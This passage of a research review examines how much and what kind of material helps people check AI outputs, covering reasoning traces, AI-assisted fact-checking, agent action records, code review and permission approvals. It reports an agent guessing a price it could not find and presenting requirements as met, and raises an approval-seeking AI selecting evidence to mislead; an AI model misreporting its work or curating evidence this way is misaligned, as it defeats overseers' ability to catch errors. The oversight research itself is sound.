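| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 0.2 |
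| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 0.4 |
| Full trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 0.6 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0 | 58.0 | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 0.5 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the full trace made people accept more right answers but not more wrong ones, which they accepted 54% of the time both with the trace and with no explanation. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The paper also concludes that only the arguments for and against helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the full trace did about as well by d′, a standard measure of that ability. Compared with the full trace, the arguments for and against mainly made people more willing to reject answers, right or wrong, which is useful if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

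d′ rises steadily from no explanation to summary to full trace. But each value has a standard error of nearly 0.2 even if all judgments are independent, so the rise could be due to chance. The summaries also came from a different model, so they could have differed from the traces in quality as well as length.

People's opinions of the traces were a poor guide to how accurately they judged the answers. They found 57% of the full traces helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 83% of the one-sided explanations. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not. But they were less accurate when they found the trace helpful, judging 56% of the answers correctly, compared with 67% when they did not.

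Other studies confirm that people dislike raw traces. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated how well they understood the reasoning, giving DeepSeek R1's traces a median score of 3.46 and summaries 4.55. Participants in a small study for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described long traces as repetitive and hard to follow. Neither result shows that summaries make judgments more accurate, and in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, full traces did at least as well as summaries.

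The layout of the reasoning may matter as much as its length. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions in six formats, in random order. Some solutions contained one planted error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of correct solutions. When the solution began with a plan, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%, yet this format got the most votes for overall favourite (26%).

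Each person judged one solution per format in this part of the study, so these percentages come from very few judgments. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% match 2 and 5 out of 26. Lim and colleagues also note that the formats differed in length and detail, so the layout may not explain the differences in results. Still, there is no sign that extra structure helped people find errors.

A shorter version of the reasoning can also hide an error by leaving it out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one chain of reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers had altered some of the chains. People reported an error in 69% of the chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of the unaltered chains. Park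 and colleagues did not vary the length of the reasoning, but the result suggests that readers of a summary may not notice when a crucial step is missing.

### The preference for longer answers

People often prefer the longer of two answers, and in debates they seem to prefer the side that presents more reasons. Preferring the longer answer can make their judgments better or worse, depending on whether that answer is the better one.

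In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared pairs of AI outputs on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting advice to a client. The researchers had instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work of "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" quality. The lawyers chose the output with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. But that output was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so the lawyers could have been responding to quality, length or both.

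To separate the two, Yang and colleagues reversed the difference in length. They kept each excellent output and generated a new version of the weaker one, which was longer than the excellent one by about as much as the original had been shorter. If the excellent output had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, for example, the new version would have about 1,400. Twelve of the lawyers then repeated 300 comparisons with the new versions. They chose the excellent output 70.3% of the time before the change and 43.7% afterwards, a drop of 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1).

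Yang and colleagues estimate the contribution of length with a simple model. Let L be the advantage of being longer and Q the advantage that comes from everything else. Then

share choosing the excellent output before = ½ + Q + L

share choosing the excellent output after = ½ + Q − L

Solving these equations gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q. Length therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage. If the outputs were equally long, the lawyers would choose the excellent one about 57% of the time.

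Bias may not account for all of the 13.3 points. A longer legal analysis can cover more exceptions and risks, so the new versions may have been better in ways that a lawyer should reward. The test also has no independent right answer, since "excellent" refers only to the instructions the model received. It shows that length strongly affects which output lawyers prefer, but it doesn't show how often length leads them to the wrong choice.

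How much the outputs differed in length seemed to matter little. When Yang and colleagues divided the original comparisons into four groups by the gap in word count, lawyers chose the output with higher intended quality 64%, 67%, 71% and 66% of the time, from the smallest gap to the largest. The lawyers may have noticed which output was longer without being influenced by how much longer it was.

Many of the lawyers probably skimmed. In half of the original comparisons, one output was longer than the other by about 600 words or more, but the median time per comparison was 1.9 minutes, enough to read about 460 words at four words a second. The lawyers could have spent up to 20 minutes. Reading more slowly might have weakened their preference for length, but Yang and colleagues did not assign different reading times to test this.

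## Experiments with source documents and search results

A judge can check an AI's answer against sources such as web pages, encyclopedia articles or a record of what the AI did, instead of reading the AI's explanation. In two experiments, people were more accurate with well-chosen passages than without help. But nearly all the experiments on sources compared one fixed set of material with no material or a different kind, so they can't show how accuracy changes as the number of sources grows.

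### Checking sentences from a chatbot

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest experiment on fact-checking AI outputs. Paid online workers judged whether single sentences from real answers by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. A typical claim, from an answer about why some lakes are green, was that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. The test set contained 1,918 sentences, and the researchers treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as correct.

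The researchers also trained an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes the most relevant passages, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

Over the whole set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual participants without help were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote among participants was right 71.3%. Using participants' votes for these 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

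Jain and colleagues then tested which parts of the AI's work helped people judge the difficult sentences. They divided participants into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help. Eight saw some combination of the search results, the selected quotations (the "evidence"), the AI's reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. The last group saw two complete outputs, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and the other with arguments that it was inaccurate. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments for the main versions.

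| Shown to the judge | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results | 68.7 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8 | 86 | About 45 |
| All of these plus confidence | No clear change | 84 | Clearly lower |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9 | No clear change | No clear change |

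(The 45% is a calculation from the other two figures in its row.)

Search results with selected evidence were the only version that significantly improved accuracy overall. They improved accuracy when the AI's verdict was right and did not reduce it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right, but cut the odds of a correct judgment by about half on sentences the AI got wrong. Showing the verdict and confidence without evidence cut those odds by about 30%. Neither the verdict alone nor reasoning without a verdict caused a statistically significant fall.

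Whether to show the verdict therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Let a be the share of sentences on which its verdict is right, G the gain in accuracy on those sentences from adding the reasoning and verdict, and L the loss on the others. The addition helps overall if

a > L / (G + L)

Here G is about 7 percentage points and L about 19, so the AI would have to be right about 74% of the time. It was right on only 60.5% of the sentences sent to people. It was right on 87.7% of the full set, so the same material could be useful there if the gain and loss were similar on easier sentences. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller versions worked better than evidence alone where the AI was more confident.

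The advantage of evidence over no help is fairly uncertain. Its p-value was 0.023, but this was one of nine comparisons with the unassisted group, and a standard correction for nine tests would require a value below about 0.006. Detecting a rise from 67.3% to 73.3% takes about 910 independent judgments per group, according to the sample-size formula from List and colleagues. Each group made roughly 1,200 judgments of the 280 sentences, but each person made about 16 of them, so the judgments were not independent. Evidence was also not significantly better than search results alone, or than evidence with reasoning and a verdict.

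Extra time probably doesn't explain the gain. Every version made people slower, but those who saw only search results took longest and improved little. Offering to double participants' hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their judgments right did not clearly raise overall accuracy, and people who saw the reasoning and verdict still relied too much on the AI when it was wrong. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a larger bonus did reduce over-reliance. The results may differ because searching the web for a fact takes more effort than tracing a path through a maze.

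The two opposing outputs contained twice as much text as the next longest version and led to the lowest accuracy. This could be overload, and Jain and colleagues suggest that people ignored the material because of its length. But the outputs also contradicted each other, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue for both sides, so length may not have been the problem.

The study also does not report separately how often people accepted false sentences and how often they rejected true ones. The last two columns of the table group sentences by whether the AI fact-checker was right, not by whether the sentence was accurate. A judge who trusts a wrong verdict might make either mistake.

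### More votes and more practice

Jain and colleagues ran another round to get enough judgments for majority votes, showing 264 people search results and evidence. Individual participants judged the 280 sentences correctly 75.1% of the time, and the majority was right 84.5% of the time. Combining these majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy on the whole set, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the votes came from people who had no help.

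Voting added 9 percentage points on the difficult sentences, more than any version of the AI's help did. Five judges who were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors would reach about 90%, so the participants probably shared some errors. An organisation with a fixed budget might still gain more from a few extra judges than from giving each judge more to read.

Practice, rather than the evidence, may explain part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the votes without help came from the first round of the study and many people in the later round had already practised the task. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they measured accuracy on, so both combined figures are probably slightly too high.

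In a third round, with about 470 people per group, evidence no longer made a significant difference to accuracy on the 280 sentences. People without help were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3% in the ten-group experiment. Showing people the full output with confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Over the whole set, combining AI and human verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy when people had no help and 90.5% when they had evidence.

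Jain and colleagues conclude that practice had made the participants better fact-checkers. Perhaps participants had learned to find good sources without the AI. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to different amounts of practice, so weaker participants may also have dropped out. Either way, an organisation that tests its reviewing tools only on new staff could overestimate how much the tools will help a year later.

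### Ten passages, an explanation or both

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* reports a smaller experiment on claims that people had written to fool others. Half of the 200 claims were true, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. The researchers assigned 16 people to each of five conditions, and each person judged 20 claims.

One group saw only the claims and was right 59% of the time. A second group could also read ten paragraphs that a search program had retrieved from Wikipedia. It was right 73% of the time and took 2.5 minutes per claim. A third group read a short explanation that ChatGPT wrote from the same paragraphs. It was right 74% of the time and took 1.0 minute per claim.

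The averages are similar, but a large difference appears when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict, which it did for 78% of them.

| Shown to the judge | Correct when the explanation was right (%) | Correct when the explanation was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 49 |
| Ten paragraphs | 79 | 54 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Ten paragraphs and explanation | 87 | 43 |
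| Explanations for and against | 73 | 56 |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. Showing explanations both for and against the claim removed most of the over-reliance on wrong explanations, but also some of the benefit of right ones. ChatGPT's explanations for the wrong side sometimes included made-up facts. For example, one supporting a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked him third in career wins, although he was fifth.

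Showing the paragraphs and the explanation together was not significantly better than showing the paragraphs alone. If we weight the two columns by how often the explanation was right, people were correct about 77% of the time with both and 73% with the paragraphs alone. With 320 judgments per condition, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, so a real gain of 4 points could easily have gone undetected.

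Adding the explanation to the paragraphs gained 8 points when the explanation was right and lost 11 when it was wrong. By the formula from the previous experiment, it would help overall if explanations were right more than about 58% of the time, a lower break-even point than before. People may have resisted wrong explanations better because they could compare them with the paragraphs. When people who had both correctly overruled an explanation, they relied on the paragraphs in 64% of cases. When people who had only the explanation correctly overruled it, the most common reason was that they noticed it contradicted itself.

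The number of paragraphs offered is a poor measure of how much people read. The paragraphs averaged 188 words, so reading all ten would take nearly eight minutes at four words a second, but people spent two and a half minutes on each claim. The screen also showed only the first paragraph in full, and people had to click to open the others. Ten paragraphs may therefore have been little more useful than the best three or four.

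The retrieved paragraphs contained everything needed to check 81.5% of the claims, and at least one of the necessary sentences for 93%. People were less accurate when something was missing. This would be consistent with a threshold effect if one of two necessary sentences is of little use without the other. But the claims with missing evidence may also have been harder, and the researchers did not test for this by removing sentences at random.

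### When searching increases belief in false news

A search can also make people less accurate if it returns bad sources. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) report five experiments in which people judged recent news articles. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common verdict served as the correct answer.

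In the first experiment, the researchers randomly encouraged some people to search online before judging. These people were 5.7 percentage points more likely to believe a false or misleading article, a relative increase of 19% (from about 30% to 36%).

In the next three experiments, people judged an article, then searched online and judged it again. Belief in false articles rose by 6.6 to 7.1 points after the search. This happened even when people searched three to six months after publication, by which time fact-checks might have appeared, and when the articles were about COVID-19, which reliable outlets covered heavily. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated an article as false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had believed it switched to false.

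These three experiments had no comparison group that judged twice without searching, so thinking again could have caused some of the change. But the first experiment had a separate control group and found an effect of similar size.

Aslett and colleagues think the main cause is a *data void*, a search for which few reliable pages exist. Unreliable outlets often use distinctive phrases that readers then type into a search engine. These outlets also often copy stories from each other, and ten results that repeat one false story provide little more evidence than a single result.

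In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the Google results that people saw. The increase in false belief was concentrated among people whose results included lower-quality sources. But the researchers did not assign people to see better or worse results, and people who choose poor search terms may also be easier to mislead.

Searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality outlets. It seems to have made people more willing to accept articles, at least from those outlets, whether true or false, which means more false acceptances but fewer false rejections.

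All five experiments compared searching with not searching, so they can't show whether a longer search would correct the mistakes of a short one. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded how much people chose to check. Its 199 participants were given six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly, with the errors placed at random. They could look up anything, but many still accepted wrong answers. Those who consulted another AI system were more accurate. Those who searched the web were not, though people may have used web searches for the questions they found hardest.

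### Checking what an AI agent did

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as browsing websites or editing code, and the record of their actions can be much longer than any of the sources above. *Atlas* (2026) describes interviews with 12 researchers whose agents ran for between under 30 minutes and over 19 hours. Several researchers needed one to two hours to make sense of a run. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), developers interviewed for an earlier study mostly checked parts of the record rather than all of it.

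Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check an agent that operates a web browser. In the first of three studies, 12 people used the agent with its ordinary record, which lists every action with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had guessed a ticket price it could not find, and only three of the six participants noticed. Participants found the record wordy and repetitive.

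The second study tested three shorter views of the record: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The full record remained available with all three.

| View | Wrong answers judged correctly (%) | Right answers judged correctly (%) | Average time per task (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39 | 92 | 391 |
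| Summary with links | 52 | 83 | 390 |
| Checklist | 65 | 100 | 525 |

People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's steps seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes the general plan easy to follow but can hide a mistake in carrying it out. The checklist had the best results, but people also spent longer with it and opened the full record more often. Each view was tested on different tasks, with only about 35 judgments per view, so the tasks themselves could have produced the differences.

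In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to the relevant steps. Twelve new participants used both this version and the ordinary record, in balanced order. They judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new version and 72.9% with the ordinary record, a difference of two judgments out of 48. They took 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new version, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary record. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in their judgment with the new version (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

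The checklist may have caused some of this false confidence because it repeated the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick beside it.

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 records of web tasks and marked every step that someone would need to trace or verify the answer. The average record had about 12 steps and 5 web pages, of which only 3 steps and 2 pages were needed. The rest were mostly failed attempts, abandoned searches and routine navigation.

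Their system, HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the pages that matter and displays them with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. It found 86% of the pages the researchers had marked, and 80% of the pages it picked were among those marked. In the user study, 14 people each checked eight answers, four of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and a standard interface with links to the visited pages for the other four. The full record was available with both.

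| Measure | Standard interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers, all tasks (%) | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| Correct final answers when the agent was right (%) | 89.3 | 96.4 |
| Correct final answers when the agent was wrong (%) | 60.7 | 67.9 |
| Average time on correctly completed tasks (seconds) | 168 | 130 |
| Average confidence (1–7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The difference in accuracy was four more correct answers out of 56, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). An experiment would need over 500 independent judgments with each interface to detect a difference of that size reliably. The time saving was much clearer, at an average of 37 seconds per task. The accuracy figures understate how many errors people spotted, because people also had to supply the right answer. Someone who noticed that the agent had searched the wrong city but failed to find the right apartment still counted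 as incorrect.

These records were short, so selection might matter more for an agent that has worked for hours. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied longer and more complex software projects, using language models instead of human judges. The models had to find important decisions that a user should check. In one test, the researchers had changed five of a program's behaviours so that they no longer matched its documentation, but the program still passed its existing tests.

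Eight models took the tests under two conditions, with direct access to the original material and with an organised view that grouped related evidence and linked it to its source. The organised view gave better results on 67 of 72 scores. Models could still lose track of material that fit within their reading limits, so giving them access to all of it was not enough. Whether people would gain as much from the organised view is unknown.

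### Separating amount from selection

Adding a verdict to a set of quotations changes both the kind and the amount of material a judge sees. The ten-group experiment by Jain and colleagues added different kinds of material in different combinations, so it can show which kinds help. But it did not vary the number of quotations on its own, which leaves open whether ten would have worked better than three.

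Some of the experiments come close to isolating the effect of selecting evidence. Jain and colleagues' AI took its evidence from snippets already in the search results, so people who saw both the AI's evidence and the search results had a guide to the material but no new source text. They were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 68.7% for people who had only the search results, though this difference could be due to chance. In the HANSEL study, both interfaces gave people the full record, and highlighting the important pages saved time. However, HANSEL also let people interact with the pages, which may explain some of the time saved.

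The benefit of selecting evidence depends on who selects it. The AI fact-checker had no incentive to mislead anyone, but an AI system trained to win approval might have one. Selected evidence can also leave out what an agent failed to do. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies wanted to know which sources the agent had not consulted and what it had looked for but not found.

An experiment could reuse the Wikipedia claims to separate the effect of how much evidence people see from the effect of how it is selected. Some people would see the one, three, five or ten paragraphs that the search program ranked highest, and others would see one, three or five paragraphs drawn at random from the same ten. Comparing results for different numbers of paragraphs would show the effect of amount, and comparing ranked with random paragraphs would show the effect of selection.

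The experiment would then have seven versions. Detecting a rise from 67% to 73% would take about 900 independent judgments per version, or roughly 6,300 in total, and more if each person judged many claims. Jain and colleagues collected about 26,000 judgments in their ten groups.

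## Field studies of reviewers with large amounts to read

The amount people review varies far more at work than in most experiments. The best records come from code review, in which programmers read each other's changes to a program before accepting them. A proposed change, called a *pull request* on many platforms, can affect a few lines or several thousand. None of the field studies below assigned these sizes at random, and extra files mostly add output to check rather than evidence about the same output.

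### Useful comments at Microsoft

Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015), in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, studied about 1.5 million comments from 190,050 reviews in five Microsoft projects. They used a program to classify each comment as useful or not, based mainly on whether the author of the change then edited code within one line of the comment. The program misclassified about 17% of comments in tests.

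Overall, 65.5% of comments were useful, and the share fell as the number of files in a change grew. The published chart covers changes of up to about 40 files, and its scale runs from roughly 60% to 70%, so the decline was probably not much more than 10 percentage points. The reviewer's experience with the file mattered more. Comments were useful 65–71% of the time when the reviewer had reviewed the file before and 32–37% when they had not.

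*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), a short summary of experience at Microsoft, comes closest to showing a threshold. It reports that the decline in useful feedback becomes noticeable only in reviews of 20 or more files. But it gives no figures for the decline, and even a steady decline becomes noticeable at some point.

The share of useful comments also doesn't measure the share of errors caught. Suppose a reviewer makes three comments on a small change, two of them useful, and ten on a large change, six of them useful. The useful share drops from 67% to 60%, although the reviewer found three times as many things worth fixing. Neither percentage shows how many problems the reviewer missed. Czerwonka and colleagues report that only about 15% of comments point to a possible defect, while at least half are about making the code easier to maintain.

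### Defects that reviewers missed

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for missed bugs in 330,343 pull requests, each with at least two files, from 182 open-source projects. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix in that file. To identify bug fixes, they searched programmers' descriptions of their changes for words such as "bug", "fix" and "crash".

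| Files in the pull request | Files with a missed bug (%) |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | Over 60 |
| 10 | 35.1 |
| 20 or more | Over 59 |

Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones give them too much to process. If so, accuracy would rise and then fall as changes get larger. But the overall association between size and missed bugs was weak (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.095). An association this weak means that pull requests of exactly ten files contained at most about 4% of the files in the study, so a few projects that often make safe ten-file changes could have produced the dip. The measure of missed bugs is also loose. It counts 57% of all files as having one, and some of the later fixes may have been unrelated to the change under review.

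The study gives clearer evidence about how reviewers spread their attention. Each extra file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. If a file in a two-file change has a 30% chance of receiving a comment, that chance falls to about 17% in a ten-file change and 8% in a twenty-file change. The average number of files with a comment would then be 0.6 for two files, 1.7 for ten and 1.5 for twenty, so it stops rising before the change reaches twenty files. However, the statistical model assumes that every extra file lowers the odds by the same proportion, so it can't reveal a threshold where the effect suddenly changes.

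Reviewers may be most likely to miss bugs in files near the end of the list. Rahman and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 people were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. The difference was much smaller in the field data, where the share of files with a missed bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth.

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) has a more reliable measure of error. It compared code reviews of Google's Chromium OS that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. Reviewers were less likely to catch the defect when the change involved more directories, and more likely to catch it when the review took longer. These results are consistent with large changes overloading reviewers and extra time helping them, but changes across many directories may also contain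 subtler defects, and reviewers who take longer may be more careful in general.

### Time spent on larger changes

Merge times increase far less than in proportion to the length of a change. If people read every line with equal care, a change twice as long would take about twice as long to read. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), a 2.7-fold increase in added lines went with a 9.6% lower rate of merging at any given moment, or about 7% lower for a doubling, among pull requests that GitHub's Copilot had not reviewed. *Empirical Study on the Amount of Changes Required for Merge Request Acceptance* (2025) examined four open-source projects and found almost no relation between the duration of a review and the amount of code that changed before acceptance, but the number of comments was strongly related to the amount of change, with correlations of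 0.64 to 0.71.

These durations include waiting, so they can't show that reviewers skim. Czerwonka and colleagues report that the median Microsoft review took about 24 hours from request to approval, although developers spent only about six hours a week reviewing. A reviewer might spend ten minutes on one change and an hour on another, and the records would show a day for both.

### Where size limits come from

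Many teams limit the size of a code change. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (Kudrjavets and Rastogi, 2023) reports that guidance for the Linux kernel mentions 100 lines, and that in Google's guidance 100 lines is reasonable and 1,000 is usually too large. Kudrjavets and Rastogi found little quantitative research behind such numbers. In their survey of 75 people who write or review code, the median answer for the largest acceptable review was 800 lines. The survey measured what people find acceptable and did not test the size at which reviewers start to miss errors.

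Vendors have also influenced the advice. Bosu and colleagues chose which factors to study partly from a 2006 book on code review published by Smart Bear, which sells review software. Their results support the general advice to keep changes small but don't establish a particular limit. The same is true of a later study by Turzo and Bosu, which found that reviews became less useful as the number of changed lines grew.

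*Pomona* (2026) describes how a team at Bloomberg limited the length of pull requests from Pomona, an AI agent that proposes small improvements to existing code. The team accepted 32 of the agent's first 39 pull requests, 25 of them with no comment beyond the required human review. It then raised the limit to 100 lines and made the system automatically reject anything longer. This was a practical decision based on a few dozen cases, and the paper calls for better measures of reviewing effort than size.

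### Reviewing code written by AI

AI can increase the size and number of changes people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. During that time, the share of pull requests the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%, and the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

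| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median size (lines changed) | 35 | 61 |
| Reviewed by at least one person (%) | 89 | 68 |
| Reviewed with a written human comment (%) | 39 | 21 |
| Reviewed by an automated system (%) | 19 | 84 |

The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers could do only a fairly fixed amount of detailed review and handled the extra work by approving more changes without comment. But a reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, and the company had also started to rely on automated review.

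Merged changes were no more likely to be reversed later. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects and maintenance problems don't lead to a reversal. After the company set its target for AI use, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author. So there is no sign that people rushed the AI-written changes they did review.

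Human review is even less common in public projects. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only 16%. But much of this is due to which projects the pull requests came from. In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people reviewed about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of human comments on the AI-written pull requests in these projects were instructions to an AI agent, though, compared with under 2% on the human-written ones.

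*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that published findings conflict on whether AI-written changes are larger and whether reviewers accept them more often, even among studies that use the same dataset. Acceptance rates would in any case be a poor measure of accuracy.

### Long and complex trials

Jury trials are more relevant than code review to the question of how much evidence a person needs for one judgment, because extra witnesses and exhibits usually bear on the same verdict. Heuer and Penrod (1994), in *Trial Complexity*, studied 75 civil and 85 criminal trials in US state and federal courts. They randomly assigned whether jurors could take notes and whether they could put written questions to witnesses. They did not assign the amount of evidence, which varied from trial to trial.

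The trial judges' questionnaire answers separated three aspects of complexity: the quantity of information, the complexity of the evidence and the complexity of the law. None was significantly related to how often the judge agreed with the jury's verdict. There was no clear sign that juries disagreed with the judge more often when they had more information.

But agreement measures accuracy only indirectly. Suppose the trial judge is right 85% of the time and the jury 90%, and their errors are independent. They would agree in 78% of cases. If long trials cut the jury's accuracy to 80%, agreement would fall only to 71%. With 80 shorter and 80 longer trials, the study could reliably detect only a drop in agreement of about 20 points or more, according to the sample-size formula from List and colleagues. The jury's accuracy would have to fall by nearly 30 points to produce that drop. Long trials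 could also mislead the trial judge and the jury in the same way, which would leave their agreement high.

An experiment can keep the case the same and assign how much information people receive. In *The Effects of Complexity on Jurors' Verdicts and Construction of Evidence*, Horowitz, Bordens and colleagues (2001) gave 120 mock jurors versions of one civil trial with either a high or a low information load. The versions also differed in whether the evidence clearly favoured the plaintiffs or was ambiguous, and in how technical the experts' language was. Verdicts favoured the plaintiffs when the evidence was clear and the language technical, so they depended on how experts presented the evidence as well as on what it showed.

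### Approving an agent's actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of requests for permission to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. People may read plans more carefully, but the difference could also arise because most individual actions are safe and users can reject a harmless plan when they want something else.

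Anthropic also commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Testers had little to read for each decision, so the decline more likely came from habit or fatigue than from too much evidence in any one request. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful.

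Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so the decline could mean that they became worse at recognising danger or more willing to approve everything. Suppose they rejected 3% of safe commands early in a session, the same rate at which ordinary users reject permission requests. If that rate later fell to 0.5%, their sensitivity (d′) would have stayed at about 0.9 and only their willingness to reject would have changed.

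Experienced users also check agents differently. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article in The Decoder about another Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. After about 750 sessions, they do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rise over that range, from about 5% to 9% of the agent's steps. Anthropic explains that experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. Neither figure measures how much users read or whether they intervene at the right moments.

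### Comparison with the controlled experiments

In both the field studies and the experiments, people don't increase their effort in proportion to the amount of material. People checking claims against ten Wikipedia paragraphs spent far less time than it would take to read them all, and code reviewers comment on a smaller share of files as code changes get larger. Both kinds of study also suggest that which material is reviewed, and by whom, can matter more than how much there is.

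The field studies provide much weaker evidence on overload, because a large change can leave more errors behind even if reviewers are just as accurate on every file. Suppose each file has a 5% chance of containing a defect and reviewers always catch 60% of defects. Reviewers would then miss at least one defect in 4% of two-file changes and 33% of twenty-file changes. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring errors per file, as Rahman and colleagues did, but the files in large changes may still be harder to review.

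Researchers could solve the problem of unknown answers by planting known errors, as in Anthropic's test. An organisation could put the same defect into small and large versions of a change, assign the versions to reviewers at random, and remove the defect before release. It could also ask reviewers how sure they were, to see whether their confidence grows faster than their accuracy, as it did in several psychology experiments. None of the code review studies above measured confidence.

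Most false rejections can't be detected in these records either. Rahman and colleagues collected only pull requests that reviewers had accepted, so their data can't be used to estimate how often reviewers rejected sound changes for being too long to check.
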